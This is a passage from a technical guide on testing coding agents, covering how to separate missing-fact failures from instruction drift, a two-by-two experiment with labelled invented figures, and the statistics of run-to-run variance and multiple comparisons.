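The fourth row often means that one score covers two faults. If the agent uses the wrong handling fee and also forgets the changelog line, supplying the fee fixes only the first fault and a fresh session fixes only the second, so the step passes only when the tester does both. Scoring the fee and the changelog line separately shows both faults directly. The two faults can also be connected. Suppose a standing instruction tells the agent to label each changelog line with a release code, and only a configuration file contains the code. The agent can label the line correctly only if it remembers the rule and has the code.

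The agent may occasionally pass when the tester supplies the fact in the original session but fail when the tester supplies it in a fresh session. The fresh session probably lacks something useful, such as what the agent learned about the code in earlier steps.

Failing a step in all four conditions doesn't prove that an agent is unable to do it. In five of the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, the agent wrote exactly the reference solution and later overwrote it. When the researchers submitted those intermediate versions, all five passed the full set of tests, so the agents had the necessary facts and could write the code. Running the tests on a copy saved after each edit would reveal such cases.

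### A two-by-two experiment

Repeating a step helps explain a single failure. To measure how much a missing fact and instruction drift each contribute to failures across many runs, the tester can vary both in the same experiment.

Suppose the request for step 8 also asks the agent to deduct a new cancellation fee of 213 cents, which `calculate_refund` doesn't include. The request gives the amount in half of the runs. In the rest, the amount is only in a configuration file that the request doesn't mention. The tester states the changelog rule in the first message of every run and, in half of each group, repeats it word for word in the request for step 8. This gives four combinations, or cells, of 40 runs each. The results below are invented.

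| Fee | Changelog rule | Correct fee at step 8 | Changelog line at step 1 | Changelog line at step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the request | Stated once | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| In an unmentioned file | Stated once | 22 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| In the request | Restated | 35 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| In an unmentioned file | Restated | 23 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

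To measure the effect of the missing fact, the tester compares the first two rows, which differ only in where the fee is. The agent uses the correct fee in 90% of runs when the request supplies it and in 55% when it doesn't, a gap of 35 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 40 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 0.092

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 18 points. The true gap is therefore probably between 17 and 53 points.

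Four of the 40 runs fail even with the fee in the request, so a missing fact can't explain those failures. In the second row, 18 runs fail. About four of those would probably have failed anyway, so context blindness explains about 14, though we can't tell from this experiment which ones.

For the rule, the tester compares the first and third rows. Compliance falls 25 points, from 95% to 70%, when the tester states the rule once, but only 5 points, from 95% to 90%, when the tester restates it. The difference is 20 points, with a margin of error between 15 and 20 points, depending on how many individual runs changed between step 1 and step 8. Restating the rule therefore seems to help, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

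These figures also meet the definition of drift. In the first row, 12 runs lacked the changelog line at step 8 but only two lacked it at step 1, so at least ten of the 12 had followed the rule at step 1.

The tester can check whether the two failures share a cause by counting the runs with both. In the second row, 18 of the 40 runs have the wrong fee and 13 have no changelog line. If the failures were independent, about six runs would have both (18 × 13 / 40). If 12 runs had both, the failures would probably share a cause, such as the agent rushing the last step.

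Forty runs per cell are too few to tell whether restating the rule also helps the agent find the fee. The gap from the missing fact is 35 points when the tester states the rule once and 30 points when the tester restates it, but the margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 26 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many runs.

### What restating a rule adds

If compliance recovers in a fresh session, this could be because the earlier conversation is gone or because the rule is now closer to the request. Restating the rule in the long session changes only the rule's position.

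Suppose the agent adds the changelog line in 90% of fresh sessions but only 70% of long ones. If restating the rule in the long sessions brings compliance back to 90%, the harness could fix the problem by repeating the rule. If restating it raises compliance only to 72%, something in the conversation makes the agent break a rule it has just read. The agent may be copying its own earlier omissions, or it may have read comments that argue against the rule. Fixing this would need a fresh session or a cleaner history.

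Restating the rule doesn't show why the agent had stopped following it. The agent might have ignored a rule that was still in its context, or compaction might have deleted the rule. The tester can check the saved summaries to see which happened.

Mohammadi and colleagues propose a similar test for facts but haven't yet run it. The tester would copy a session just before an edit and create versions in which the same required fact is absent, appears early, appears recently, or has been refreshed. Irrelevant text of equal length would serve as a control. If agents did better when the fact appeared recently than when it appeared early, its position would matter as well as its presence.

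### How much results vary between runs

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran agents ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories in total. Across ten runs with the same settings, the highest and lowest success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Success rates still varied when they set the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely next token. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

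The variation on individual tasks was much larger. One agent succeeded on 34.4% of attempts. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% on all five. On the 37.4% of tasks that make up the difference, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others with nothing changed between them. A single failure on such a task is therefore poor evidence that the agent is unable to do it.

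Small differences between agents can be just as misleading. On *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build changing web applications, the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differed by 0.001, while each model's own score varied by about 0.025 between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination first 28–44% of the time. Reliable comparisons would have required roughly 39 to 113 runs of each combination.

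Mohammadi and colleagues' results seem much more stable. They ran 30 combinations of benchmark, agent and condition twice, on different dates, for a total of 404 trials. Whether the agent got full marks changed in only 4.8% of matched trials. But this figure doesn't apply to every task. If an agent passes with probability *p*, two independent runs disagree with probability

2p(1 − p).

If two identical runs disagree 4.8% of the time, the pass rate is about 2.5% or 97.5%, so most of the combinations probably passed or failed almost every time. In the two-by-two experiment, agents pass 55% of the time when the fee is in an unmentioned file. At that rate, two identical runs would disagree almost half the time.

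One successful run with the fact supplied is little evidence that the fact made the difference if the agent would have passed half the time without it. A tester diagnosing a failed step should therefore run each condition about ten times, which is enough to distinguish 2 passes from 9, but not 5 from 9.

Mohammadi and colleagues withdrew one of their findings after adding runs. In 12 trials, their reading score seemed to distinguish a small repository from one padded with irrelevant code, with an AUC of 0.83. With 20 trials in each condition, the AUC was 0.55, little better than chance.

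### Grouping by task and counting comparisons

Repeated runs of one task show how an agent behaves on that task, not on others like it. Suppose the 40 runs in each cell had come from four tasks, with ten runs of each. The gaps between the supplied and unmentioned fee might be 60, 50, 30 and 0 points. The average is still 35, but the tester has only four gaps to predict how an agent would do on a new task. The 95% margin is about 42 points instead of 18, so the average gap on such tasks could be zero. Adding tasks would narrow the margin more than adding runs of the same four.

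The tester should use the same tasks in every cell and calculate the gap separately for each task. Otherwise, harder tasks in one cell could create a difference unrelated to the fact or the rule. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that differences in task difficulty can even reverse a result. When they compared each agent's runs across different tasks, failed runs tended to be longer than successful ones, because hard tasks produced both long runs and failures. When they compared different agents on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter. The second comparison has its own weakness, since weaker agents may stop sooner.

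You need repeated runs even when you have many tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two methods with one run each. A statistical test correctly described those two runs, but it couldn't establish that the methods differed, because another pair of runs might have given a different result.

The more comparisons a tester makes, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared the 12 unsolved tasks with 25 similar tasks that every agent had solved, using 90 features. Five features differed at the 5% level, but chance alone would produce 4.5 on average. Four of the five described the tests and were probably related to one another. The clearest difference was in the number of tests an agent had to make pass, which averaged 2.42 for the unsolved tasks and 1.24 for the solved ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção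 didn't rely on these results alone and also read the trajectories.

A drift test can easily create the same problem. Three rules scored at eight steps give 24 comparisons. If there were no drift and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 71% chance that at least one looked significant (1 − 0.95^24). The tester can prevent this by choosing the main comparison before the first run, such as compliance with the changelog rule at step 8. To correct for all 24 comparisons, the tester can divide the 5% threshold by 24 and count a result only if its p-value is below about 0.002.
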